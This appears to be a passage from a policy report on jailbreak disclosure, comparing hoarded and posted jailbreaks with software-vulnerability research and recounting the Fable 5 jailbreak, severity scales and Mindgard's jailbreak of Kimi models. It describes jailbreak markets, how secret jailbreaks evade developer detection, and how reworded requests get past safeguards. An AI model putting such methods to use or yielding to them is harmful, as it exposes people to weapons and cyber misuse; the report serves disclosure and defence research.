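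Rediscovery is harder to observe. Paid and public prompts are similar, possibly because two people had the same idea, but copying is a simpler explanation. A hoarder can't know that someone else has found the same jailbreak until it stops working.

A new model can end a jailbreak that no one has noticed. When OpenAI retired two old models, three of the nine services that Lin and colleagues studied stopped working the same day. Those services didn't need a jailbreak, but a jailbreak that worked only on those models would have stopped working too. Replacing a model affects posted and secret jailbreaks equally, which limits how much longer secrecy can make a jailbreak last. If a developer replaces its main model every three months and most jailbreaks don't carry over, few secret jailbreaks will last much longer than three months.

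### The seller's dilemma

Each sale brings in money but also makes the jailbreak more likely to fail, because every new buyer uses it and might leak it. The earlier formula can illustrate the size of this effect if it includes an invented 0.1% chance per day that any given buyer leaks or reports the jailbreak. The other inputs are the same as before, with each buyer making five requests a day. A subscription costs $50 a month.

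| Buyers | Closure rate | Expected lifespan | Income if buyers pay by the day | Income if buyers pay monthly in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0065 | 154 days | $256 | $282 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 50 days | $833 | $1,108 |
| 100 | 0.155 | 6.5 days | $1,075 | $5,048 |

If buyers pay by the day, going from 10 customers to 100 cuts the time the jailbreak works by 87% and raises the seller's income by only 29%. The seller can't earn more than about $1,100, however many customers there are. An honest seller would therefore stop at a few dozen customers, or find one willing to pay about $160 a month, who would bring in as much as ten ordinary customers while the jailbreak kept working three times as long.

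A seller who is paid in advance has no reason to limit the number of buyers. He could collect $50 from each of 100 people, even if most of them got only about a week of use. The services in Lin and colleagues' study that charged by the month had this incentive. WormGPT took in $28,325 in under two months, and at least some of its customers never received access. Its revenue was slightly more than the largest bounty Anthropic offered in 2025 for a universal jailbreak of its defences, so the bounty looks like the safer way for a skilled finder with a strong jailbreak to earn a similar amount.

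Sellers can ease the dilemma. They can replace jailbreaks regularly, as BRUTUS seems to do, so that no single failure ends the business. Some screen their customers, and the vendor of DarkBERT refused to sell to Lin and colleagues after they asked too many questions about what it could do. Sellers who run an open-weight model avoid the problem completely, because extra customers don't make a patch come sooner. But customers can still be exposed. A 2026 breach of WormGPT revealed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users, according to Help Net Security.

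In this model, the jailbreaks that last longest are sold once, at a high price, to a buyer who uses them sparingly. Such a sale needs no public advert, so researchers who study forums will mostly miss it. They see the crowded, cheap part of the market, where jailbreaks can be expected to stop working quickly.

### Replaying new jailbreaks against old logs

Private jailbreaks plausibly outlive posted ones, because a developer has one fewer way to learn about them, but the evidence is weak. In the 2023 market data, sold prompts worked for months, as did posted prompts at the time. The 2026 threat reports measure how long accounts last, not how long jailbreaks work, and jailbreakers' beliefs don't come from a controlled test. This evidence would look much the same if secrecy added only a few weeks.

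A developer could test the claim by searching its stored conversations for earlier uses of each new jailbreak it learns about, whether from a bounty hunter, a public post or an undercover purchase. After learning about the quiz trick, the bookshop would look for anyone who had asked for a quiz with an answer key since the chatbot opened. It would search for the exact string, then use a classifier trained on variations to look for other versions of the trick.

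Because the model may have refused a matching request, the developer would have to check that the answer was harmful. It would also have to exclude the finder's own practice attempts. For each jailbreak, the developer would then have the date of the first successful use by somebody else, the number of accounts involved and the number of uses before anyone noticed.

Even the 30 days of records that Anthropic is moving towards keeping would help show how long secret jailbreaks last. If they last 67 days on average and stop working at a constant rate, about 64% would still work after 30 days, so their earliest recorded uses would often date from the start of the log. If they last 10 days on average, only about 5% would still work after 30 days.

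The same search would estimate how often a ring already has a jailbreak when someone else finds it. In the worked example, posting a jailbreak broke even when that chance was about 1%. If a developer replayed 300 new jailbreaks and found no earlier use of any of them, the chance would probably be below 1%. The search would miss secret jailbreaks that nobody else ever finds, but publishing helps with those only when a patch happens to cover them.

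To compare secret jailbreaks with posted ones, the developer would also need to record when each one stopped working, and compare jailbreaks of similar strength on the same model. Otherwise, the secret ones might last longer just because people tend to post their weaker jailbreaks. The developer could use Anthropic's scheme for grading cyber jailbreaks to group them roughly by strength, if it left out the part of the grade that depends on how public a jailbreak is.

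Outsiders can do a limited version of this by testing a new jailbreak on older dated snapshots of a model. The test would show the longest time anyone could have used the jailbreak on those versions, but not whether anyone did.

The logs are probably least complete for careful users. Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic doesn't store their conversations, and the banned virology platform used such an agreement to hide its content. A developer could run the search on those customers' traffic only from the day it learned of the jailbreak, and would have to report the earlier period as missing.

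## What does the record of software vulnerabilities show?

Nobody who hoards jailbreaks has let researchers study a private collection, but a group that collects software vulnerabilities has. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's maker didn't intend, such as read other people's files. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Someone who finds a vulnerability has the same choices as someone who finds a jailbreak, and researchers have measured the results of those choices since the early 2000s.

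### A private collection of exploits

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 exploits from a private group of vulnerability researchers, covering 2002 to 2016. The exploits used zero-days, which are flaws without a public fix, and more than half of these flaws were still unknown to the public.

Ablon and Bogart, who did the study at the research institute RAND, had reliable dates for 127 of the exploits. They used survival analysis, which accounts for exploits that were still secret when the study ended. They estimated that the exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the group found the vulnerability. Roughly a quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

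A constant closure rate with the same average lifetime would produce a similar spread, with a quarter of the exploits ending within two years and a quarter still working after 9.6 years. That rate would be about 0.0004 a day, less than a tenth of the 0.005 assumed earlier for an unused jailbreak.

Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a vulnerability that predicted how long it would last. Neither severe vulnerabilities nor those in widely available programs were more likely than others to be fixed quickly, according to The Intercept (2017).

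After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of vulnerabilities. But the exploits' average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13% stop working each year. Software upgrades, which The Intercept says made some exploits obsolete, may explain part of the difference. An upgrade can remove a vulnerability that nobody else knew about, just as a new AI model can stop a secret jailbreak from working.

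The 5.7% also leaves out some rediscovery. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often vulnerabilities became public, while critics of government secrecy worry about rivals who find the same vulnerability and keep it secret. Someone deciding whether to post a jailbreak has the same worry about a ring that already has it, and RAND's figure doesn't measure how likely that is.

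### How often do two people report the same flaw?

Herr, Schneier and Morris (*Taking Stock*, 2017) used public and company records instead of a private collection. They counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it to the software's maker. Nearly all the vulnerabilities in their sample were of high or critical severity, but the sample also included medium-severity ones for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic.

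| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Reported more than once | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the corrected figures. The first version of the paper gave 15% to 20%, which The Hill reported in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* and people still quote. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes soon after that version was published. The revised paper removed Chrome duplicates that Google's automated testing had generated and cases where one person had reported the same flaw repeatedly.

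Even the corrected rates are probably too low. People have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public, so the count mostly covers the weeks between the first report and the fix. Criminals who find the same flaw don't report it. Records can also leave out a second discovery. Two teams independently found Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that had gone unnoticed for years, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

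Heartbleed also suggests why the rediscovery rates might be too high. Researchers watch each other's work, so when one finds a flaw in a component, others start looking there. Herr and colleagues admit they can't tell how many of their rediscoveries were independent.

Less serious flaws seem to be easier to rediscover. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two severity tiers.

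### Why the two estimates differ

The studies differ most over short periods. RAND put the chance of rediscovery within 90 days at less than 1%, while Herr and colleagues put it at 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android. They called the difference striking and disagreed with RAND's figure.

Much of the difference probably comes from which flaws each team studied. RAND's came from a skilled group, and Ablon and Bogart believe the group's collection resembles what a sophisticated government might hold. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to the software's makers, and more of those are easy to find. About 60% of RAND's collection affected closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's, while all of the software in the other study was open source.

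The two studies also measure rediscovery from different starting points. RAND counts from when the private group finds a vulnerability, which gives nobody else a reason to look for it. The other study counts from when the vulnerability is reported to the maker, often while other people are searching the same code. At a joint panel with Herr, Ablon stressed that the interval examined can change the rediscovery percentage significantly (slides in Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*).

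RAND's figure is therefore the better guide to how long a skilled hoarder can expect to keep a strong find, while the higher figures better fit the ordinary finds that most people post.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

RAND's collection may have included exploits that nobody had used. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) studied vulnerabilities that attackers were already using. The researchers worked at the antivirus company Symantec and used its records of files downloaded on 11 million real computers. They looked up when malicious files that exploited known vulnerabilities had first appeared. If a file had appeared before its vulnerability became public, they had found a zero-day attack.

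They found 18 such vulnerabilities from 2008 to 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to a zero-day attack. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before the vulnerability became public, with a median of 8 months and an average of 312 days.

That average is about an eighth of RAND's 6.9 years. Use probably explains some of the difference, because defenders can notice an attack but not an unused exploit. But the method can find only vulnerabilities that eventually became public, so it misses those kept secret longest. The comparison therefore can't show how much use shortens the time a vulnerability stays secret.

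After disclosure, attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. In the earlier jailbreak example, posting the jailbreak raises use from the ring's 100 a day to 5,000, a factor of 50, which is within that range. The increase in attacks overstates the extra harm, though, because it includes failed attacks, and up-to-date antivirus software can usually catch attacks once a vulnerability is public. Before disclosure, most attacks hit only a few computers, which the attackers had probably chosen carefully.

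### Could finding and publishing flaws do more harm than good?

Security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that reporting a software flaw could do more harm than staying silent. He imagines someone who is the first to discover a flaw and doesn't want to exploit it. If the finder reports it, the maker publishes a fix, and attackers exploit the computers whose owners haven't installed it. If the finder says nothing, there is no harm unless an attacker finds the same flaw. In that case, attackers exploit it secretly until it is disclosed, and then the same public attacks follow.

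Reporting therefore reduces harm only if

chance of rediscovery × (secret harm + public harm) > public harm

If public attacks would do 100 units of harm and secret ones 25, publishing reduces expected harm only if the chance of rediscovery is above 80%. The earlier break-even point for jailbreaks was near 1% because that calculation assumed that a ring's secret use does far more harm than public use.

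To estimate the chance of rediscovery, Rescorla asked whether people were running out of flaws to find. If they were, discoveries should slow down as a program ages. Using 1,391 vulnerabilities from a US government database, he found no clear slowdown in any of the four systems he examined separately, including Windows NT 4.0. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software. Of the four groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries.

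If the supply of flaws is practically endless, two people will almost never find the same one, and publishing a flaw only helps attackers. Rescorla also considered the case least favourable to his argument, in which the supply halves every few years (he gives both 2.5 and 3.5) and somebody eventually finds every flaw. Keeping quiet then only postpones the public attacks, but he argued that harm later is better than harm now. If future harm counts for 3% less each year, reporting is worthwhile only when secret attacks would add at least 12% to the total harm. If it counts for 12% less each year, they would have to add at least 52%.

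He doubted that secret attacks add even 10%, partly because some observers believed that secret flaws leak after about a month. Bilge and Dumitras later found that the period was about ten times as long, which weakens that reason. But the surge in attacks after disclosure supports his view that most attacks happen once a flaw is public.

In an email exchange with Rescorla (2004), Thor Lancelot Simon disputed the assumption that two people seldom find the same bug. He wrote that in his experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

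In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment looked at Microsoft security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and found that just under 8% credited more than one finder. He also argued that finders were depleting the supply of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD, but his later work with Stuart Schechter found that this started later and went more slowly than he had first estimated.

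Rediscovery makes the case for reporting stronger than Rescorla thought, but in his model it still depends on how much harm secret attacks do. At RAND's 5.7% a year, the chance of rediscovery over ten years is about 44%, so secret attacks would have to do about a quarter more harm than public ones before reporting was worthwhile. Over a single year, even at Android's 21.9%, they would have to do more than three times as much.

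Rescorla's model leaves out the effect of publicity on software makers. He acknowledged the common view that embarrassment makes companies write safer software, but said there was no good evidence for it. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora and colleagues model a publication deadline that affects how quickly companies patch, which gives publication a benefit that Rescorla doesn't count. However, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure spreads attacks faster.

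### Shorter deadlines and leaks in 2026

AI has made these older measurements less reliable. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, helped make 90 days the usual time between telling a company about a flaw and telling the public. It has also allowed 30 extra days after a patch for users to install it. According to Hackaday, a technology news site, Project Zero is dropping the extra days and will cut the 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

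Project Zero says that language models now help attackers find bugs so quickly that defenders should assume attacks begin as soon as a patch appears. The team itself now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it used to find a few a year. For reports made from January 2027, Anthropic is shortening its own deadlines for software flaws to 30 days for serious ones and 45 for the rest. It gives a similar reason, arguing that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

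If that is right, vulnerabilities are now rediscovered faster than in the data from RAND and from Herr and colleagues, which predates these models. The 6.9-year average probably overstates how long a hoarded exploit would last today.

Details of vulnerabilities shared under an embargo, an agreement to say nothing until a fix is ready, have also leaked. In October 2026, details of PHP2Shell, a flaw in the programming language PHP, got out early, and PHP's developers had to rush their release. On November 17, Calif, the security firm that had found PHP2Shell, announced that details of Java4Shell, a flaw in the software that runs Java programs, had leaked too. Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes that afternoon.

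Two leaks of vulnerabilities that one firm discovered aren't enough to estimate how often embargoes fail, because Hackaday doesn't report how many held. But they show that a deadline of 30 or 90 days is only the longest a vulnerability should stay secret, since it can leak sooner.

Faster patching has drawbacks too. Hackaday cites a Reuters report in which experts and US officials blame rushed patches for a recent string of outages at airlines, banks and workplaces. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a hurried classifier that refuses harmless requests.

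### What carries over to jailbreaks?

The multi-year lifetimes of software vulnerabilities almost certainly don't carry over to jailbreaks. If a developer replaces its main model every three months, a jailbreak would have to survive about 28 replacements to last 6.9 years. 0DIN's results suggest that a single replacement can stop most existing jailbreaks.

A model's developer can also often search its own logs for earlier uses of a new jailbreak. A company that sells software usually can't do the same for a new exploit, because its software runs on other people's machines. Even Symantec's data from 11 million computers covered only a sample.

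Attacks surge after a jailbreak is published, as they do after a software vulnerability is disclosed, but only until the developer fixes the model. Software attacks continue for months because many owners are slow to install patches. To fix Log4Shell, for example, a company has to replace the Log4j library everywhere it runs, including inside every packaged application. A jailbreak may spread even faster than a software exploit, because copying a prompt takes no technical skill, but the developer can stop everyone from using it with one change to the hosted model.

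Rescorla wrote that quicker patching would make disclosure look better, and that fixing a flaw without disclosing it would change the calculation. Software makers find it difficult to fix flaws without revealing them because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed. Users of a hosted model never receive a copy, so they can only send it requests and see which ones now fail.

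Secret jailbreaks last longer because fixes for them are usually incomplete. A software engineer can usually correct the particular mistake, as Java's developers could with a miscalculated length. A model that has learned to be too helpful when someone asks for a quiz has no faulty line to correct, so some rewordings of the jailbreak usually survive the fix. If patches are the main threat to a hoarder's jailbreak and each has only a 50% chance of covering it, the jailbreak will last about twice as long as it would if every patch covered it.

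Software has a milder version of this problem. Herr and colleagues note that the patch for one flaw in Stagefright, the part of Android that plays media files, left many related flaws open. Java4Shell is a heap overflow, a kind of mistake programmers have known about for decades. A jailbreak string is like a single flaw, which one patch can fix, while a technique is more like a kind of flaw, which keeps reappearing.

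It's less clear whether the rediscovery rates apply to jailbreaks. They run from about 0.00016 per day (RAND's 5.7% a year) to 0.0025 per day (Android's first 90 days). Even the higher figure is half the background rate of 0.005 assumed for an unused jailbreak, so new models would have to account for the rest. Strong universal jailbreaks might be rediscovered at a rate nearer the lower end, since very few contestants found one in Anthropic's public challenge. The rate for simple jailbreaks might be above the upper end because anyone can stumble on them.

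Measuring this for jailbreaks would first require a definition of when two jailbreaks are the same. Engineers can check whether two software reports lead to the same code, but two jailbreaks can be different strings that use the same technique, as the bookshop's quiz and crossword requests were. For someone deciding whether to publish, the most useful test is whether one patch would stop both jailbreaks.

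## What happens when a jailbreak is reported in private?

A private report leads to a patch only if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it. In 2026, one company left a report unanswered for weeks. Another report that year led the US government to restrict a new model three days after its release.

### Where can a finder send a report?

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay bounties for jailbreaks that get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A finder has to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement, and submit the jailbreak to a company that grades it against criteria the finder hasn't seen. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want these programmes to run all year and cover more subjects, instead of opening for a month or two with a narrow target.

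The agreements are a particular problem when one jailbreak works on several companies' models, because the terms don't clearly let a finder warn a second company. If a technique works on eight companies' chatbots, as Inception did in 2025, a finder who takes one company's bounty might not be allowed to warn the other seven.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids this. Anyone can submit a jailbreak through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and can also report it to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the cyber programme just after the government had restricted Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak. That is plausible, though there is also a safety reason to be stricter about weapons. Reworded versions of a jailbreak often still work after a patch, so publishing a patched jailbreak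 about nerve agents could still do serious harm.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, as Peng and colleagues found in experiments. Google's chatbot has a thumbs-down button and a form for reporting unlawful content, but neither has a place to explain how a jailbreak works.

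In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address SpaceXAI gives for problems with its models. His report had screenshots that included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Fear of lawsuits might explain some of this. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's own record of a risk might later help someone prove negligence. But an unanswered email is also a record, so this fear better explains why companies don't set up a reporting channel than why they ignore messages they have received.

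Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee they will act.

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it to CERT/CC, which has handled software flaws since 1988, instead of relying on one developer. CERT/CC tells all the affected companies, gives them a limited time to fix the problem and then publishes a notice, so no company can keep the finding secret forever. But it can't force them to fix anything. When it published its notice on the Inception jailbreak, most of the companies had not yet given it a statement.

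The finder can also tell a government, unless a bounty agreement forbids it. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government itself when someone finds a significant jailbreak, and to share the new safeguards so that officials can test them.

### Legal protection and shared reports

Looking for jailbreaks usually breaks a developer's terms of use, because the tester has to ask for forbidden things. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to punish people who do this in good faith. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, called for such protections and for shared systems to handle reports. Their article introduced the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which found that the AI field has no culture of reporting flaws, few channels for reports, and no legal protection for outside testers.

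Under the proposals, testers would avoid harming real users, protect people's privacy, describe each flaw on a standard form, and give the developer a chance to fix it before publishing it. In return, developers would offer testers a safe harbour. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, backed the paper on behalf of their company, which would probably get more business if developers adopted the proposals.

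The shared reporting system has made the most progress. On July 1, 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre announced FLARE-AI, a free tool for sending one report to everyone who needs it, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The paper behind the tool, *FLARE-AI* (2026), audited 12 existing reporting systems and found that people who discover flaws often don't know what to report or where, and that organisations receiving reports rarely pass them on. At launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them.

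CERT/CC is one of the intended destinations for reports made through FLARE-AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where CERT/CC is based, its experts will review these reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. If CERT/CC gave these numbers to jailbreaks, each would have a public identifier and date, making it much easier to measure how long companies take to fix them. It isn't clear that an ordinary jailbreak would qualify.

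Legal protection seems to have improved more slowly. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still warned that safe harbours may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because developers often exclude them from their security programmes. Someone who wants to test whether Gemini will help with weapons therefore has little more protection than in early 2025.

Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has an agreement for sharing such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to publish how much they use it.

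### How the Fable 5 report led to a shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5's safeguards made it fit for the public, so a way around them was bound to worry people who feared Mythos 5.

Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. By Thursday, June 11, Amazon had also taken its concerns to senior officials, according to Politico's reporting, cited in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative, though one of Politico's sources said the government had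 asked Amazon for feedback. Anthropic had two days at most to deal with the report before officials knew about it.

Accounts of the next day differ. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the government spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A person familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove it and had not heard of any national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the 90 minutes came at the end of the talks.

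On the evening of Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreign citizens living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check nationality quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with its new classifier. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Paubox, a company blog, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve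 Fable 5".

The model was offline for 19 days, but some of that time probably went to negotiation. Anthropic hasn't published when the classifier was ready, so 19 days is only an upper limit on how long the fix took.

Requests blocked by the fix go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, one of the eight models that produced the same attack demonstration as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8 has safeguards that refuse these requests, the fix only sends them to another model that can carry them out. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

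### Was it a serious jailbreak?

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow, that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that other models could do the same. It said that if governments recalled models on those grounds, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and runs Luta Security, also thought the case was weak. Willison (2026) quotes her comments from Matteo Wong's article in The Atlantic. Anthropic had shown her the White House's report and asked for her opinion, and she said the company wasn't paying her. By her account, the testers gave Fable 5 deliberately insecure code. The model refused one request about the code but complied with a differently worded one, and the testers then did some further steps by hand. She called this "the model working as intended" for defence.

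Anthropic chose the expert and ran the comparison itself, so neither is independent evidence. But anyone with access to the eight models and the Amazon report could repeat the comparison, and nobody seems to have published a result that contradicts it.

The government's concern makes more sense if the jailbreak is seen as a warning about the safeguards than if it is judged by what it produced. Anthropic had said that the earlier Mythos model could do serious damage in the wrong hands. If a change of wording could get past the safeguards within three days, officials could reasonably wonder what a determined attacker would manage in three months. ITPro reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the most capable models in general, not just Anthropic's.

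The answer depends on how the safeguards fail. Anthropic says the Amazon technique worked only on requests within its safety margin, which are probably harmless but which its classifiers block as a precaution. A technique that works on those requests may not work on harmful ones. Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and *AI Security Leaderboard* found none either. This supports Anthropic's view, though the government had to decide within days, before most of this evidence existed.

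Financial Express also relays a report from the news site Semafor that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the same method. The report doesn't explain why officials suspected this. Anthropic said that officials had never raised Chinese access with it and that it blocks its products inside China. The block doesn't rule out Chinese access, because other people have hidden their location to use Claude, according to Anthropic's own misuse reports.

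If the suspicion is right, somebody else found the jailbreak independently or got it through a leak within three days of the model's release. That is possible, since two teams found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other. It would also make a quick shutdown look more reasonable. Anthropic could test the suspicion by searching its logs from June 9 to June 12 for the technique, but it doesn't seem to have published the results of such a search.

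### How the severity scales work

Part of the problem in June was that nobody had agreed on what makes a jailbreak serious. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes that the two scales strongly resemble each other and that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on its scale before then.

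Both scales score a jailbreak on four axes. They cover only cyber jailbreaks, but the bookshop chatbot is a simpler example of what each axis measures.

The most important axis is capability gain, or uplift. If the ending of the detective novel is already on Wikipedia, a customer who tricks the chatbot into naming the murderer gains nothing. Anthropic would score this as zero and record the jailbreak as "informational" without scoring it further. If the novel isn't out yet and the chatbot is the only way to learn the ending, the gain is large. Anthropic's top score of 4 is for output as good as an expert's, or help that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. The Forum's top score of 3 is for a jailbroken model that performs about as well as one without safeguards.

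Breadth is the number of different things a technique unlocks. A trick that works on one novel scores higher if it also gets the chatbot to reveal customers' addresses. On the Forum's scale, a jailbreak gets full marks if it works on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign. Anthropic gives zero to a technique that works on only one software flaw.

The ease axis measures how easy the jailbreak is to use once someone knows it. The score would be high if any customer could paste one sentence and get the murderer's name, and low if it took an hour of skilled prompting. The Forum calls this ease of deployment and gives its highest score when a novice can launch an automated attack with little effort.

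Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get the technique. If a customer has posted the quiz trick on a fan forum, it gets the top score on both scales. Anthropic gives zero if the technique takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum gives zero for barriers of cost or access, such as needing heavy spending on the model, a privileged account or specialised computers.

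Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The company can then raise the level but not lower it. The Forum also adds its scores, but capability gain limits how high or low the total can go.

A jailbreak's score can fall over time because both scales compare it with existing tools. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became famous in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner finds that flaw.

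The comparison also makes each developer's score depend on other developers' safeguards. One of the eight models that matched Fable 5 was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose Kimi models are open-weight. As weaker and less protected models catch up, the same jailbreaks of the best-defended models will score lower.

### One jailbreak, scored as public and as confidential

Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to write working attacks on one common type of website, and the model does this somewhat better than free tools. The scores below are invented. For simplicity, every axis runs from 0 to 3, although Anthropic's capability gain axis goes up to 4.

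| Axis | Public | Confidential, Anthropic's rule | Confidential, Forum's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of use | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 7 |

The public version scores 8 out of 12 on either scale. If a trusted person reports the jailbreak and tells nobody else, Anthropic's rule removes all three marks for discoverability, which could lower the jailbreak's level. On the Forum's scale, the score would probably depend on how hard the jailbreak was to find. If it took the finder an afternoon, an attacker could probably find it just as quickly, so it might keep two of the three marks.

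0DIN, the company that pays bounties for jailbreaks, does not consider whether a jailbreak is public when scoring it. The formula in its *Jailbreak Evaluation* combines the share of companies affected (25%), the share of models affected (15%), the share of subjects the jailbreak can be adapted to (30%), and the fidelity of the output (30%). A jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, can be adapted to two of three subjects, and has 80% fidelity scores 6.95 out of 10. The formula also does not measure capability gain, so a jailbreak that gives people nothing new can still score well.

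Giving a confidential jailbreak a lower score makes sense if a developer has two jailbreaks to fix and only enough staff for one. In this report's worked example, a public post leads to 5,000 uses a day, while a jailbreak known only to the finder and the developer leads to none.

But Anthropic's score of zero assumes that nobody else has the jailbreak, which the reporter can't know. In software, estimates of the chance that someone else finds a flaw within 90 days range from under 1% to about 20%. If a group of twenty already has the jailbreak and the low score leads the developer to fix it in ten days instead of one, the group gets about 870 more uses instead of 99. A developer could avoid this by searching its logs for earlier uses before giving a score of zero.

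The rule also gives finders an incentive to post jailbreaks publicly, since one they keep confidential may get a slower response. Anthropic promises to start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed them, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. But a jailbreak is less likely to be rated that severe if its finder keeps it confidential.

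### Mindgard's unanswered emails to Moonshot

In July 2026, Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, got two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to give advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a bdnews24.com report, relays the BBC's account. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27 and again a week later, then published its findings on September 12, 47 days after the first email. Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked the company for comment in September.

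Moonshot then told the BBC that it welcomed outside testing, was holding an internal review and was talking to Mindgard. It also said its models had refused such requests at a high rate in its own tests. Both this and Mindgard's account may be true, because one technique can work well against a model that usually refuses.

The episode is weak evidence that the models give usable advice on weapons, because the researchers didn't establish whether any of the advice would work, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Mindgard also sells security testing, so it benefits from the publicity.

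The Mindgard case is better evidence about reporting, although it comes mainly from Mindgard's side. In Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian report on the BBC's story, Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, defends the decision to publish. He says that Mindgard warned the developer first and left out essential details of the method. Publishing that way puts pressure on a developer without giving readers a working jailbreak, much as Pliny did by announcing a technique and withholding it. It also gives the developer less information, and Moonshot did ask Mindgard for more.

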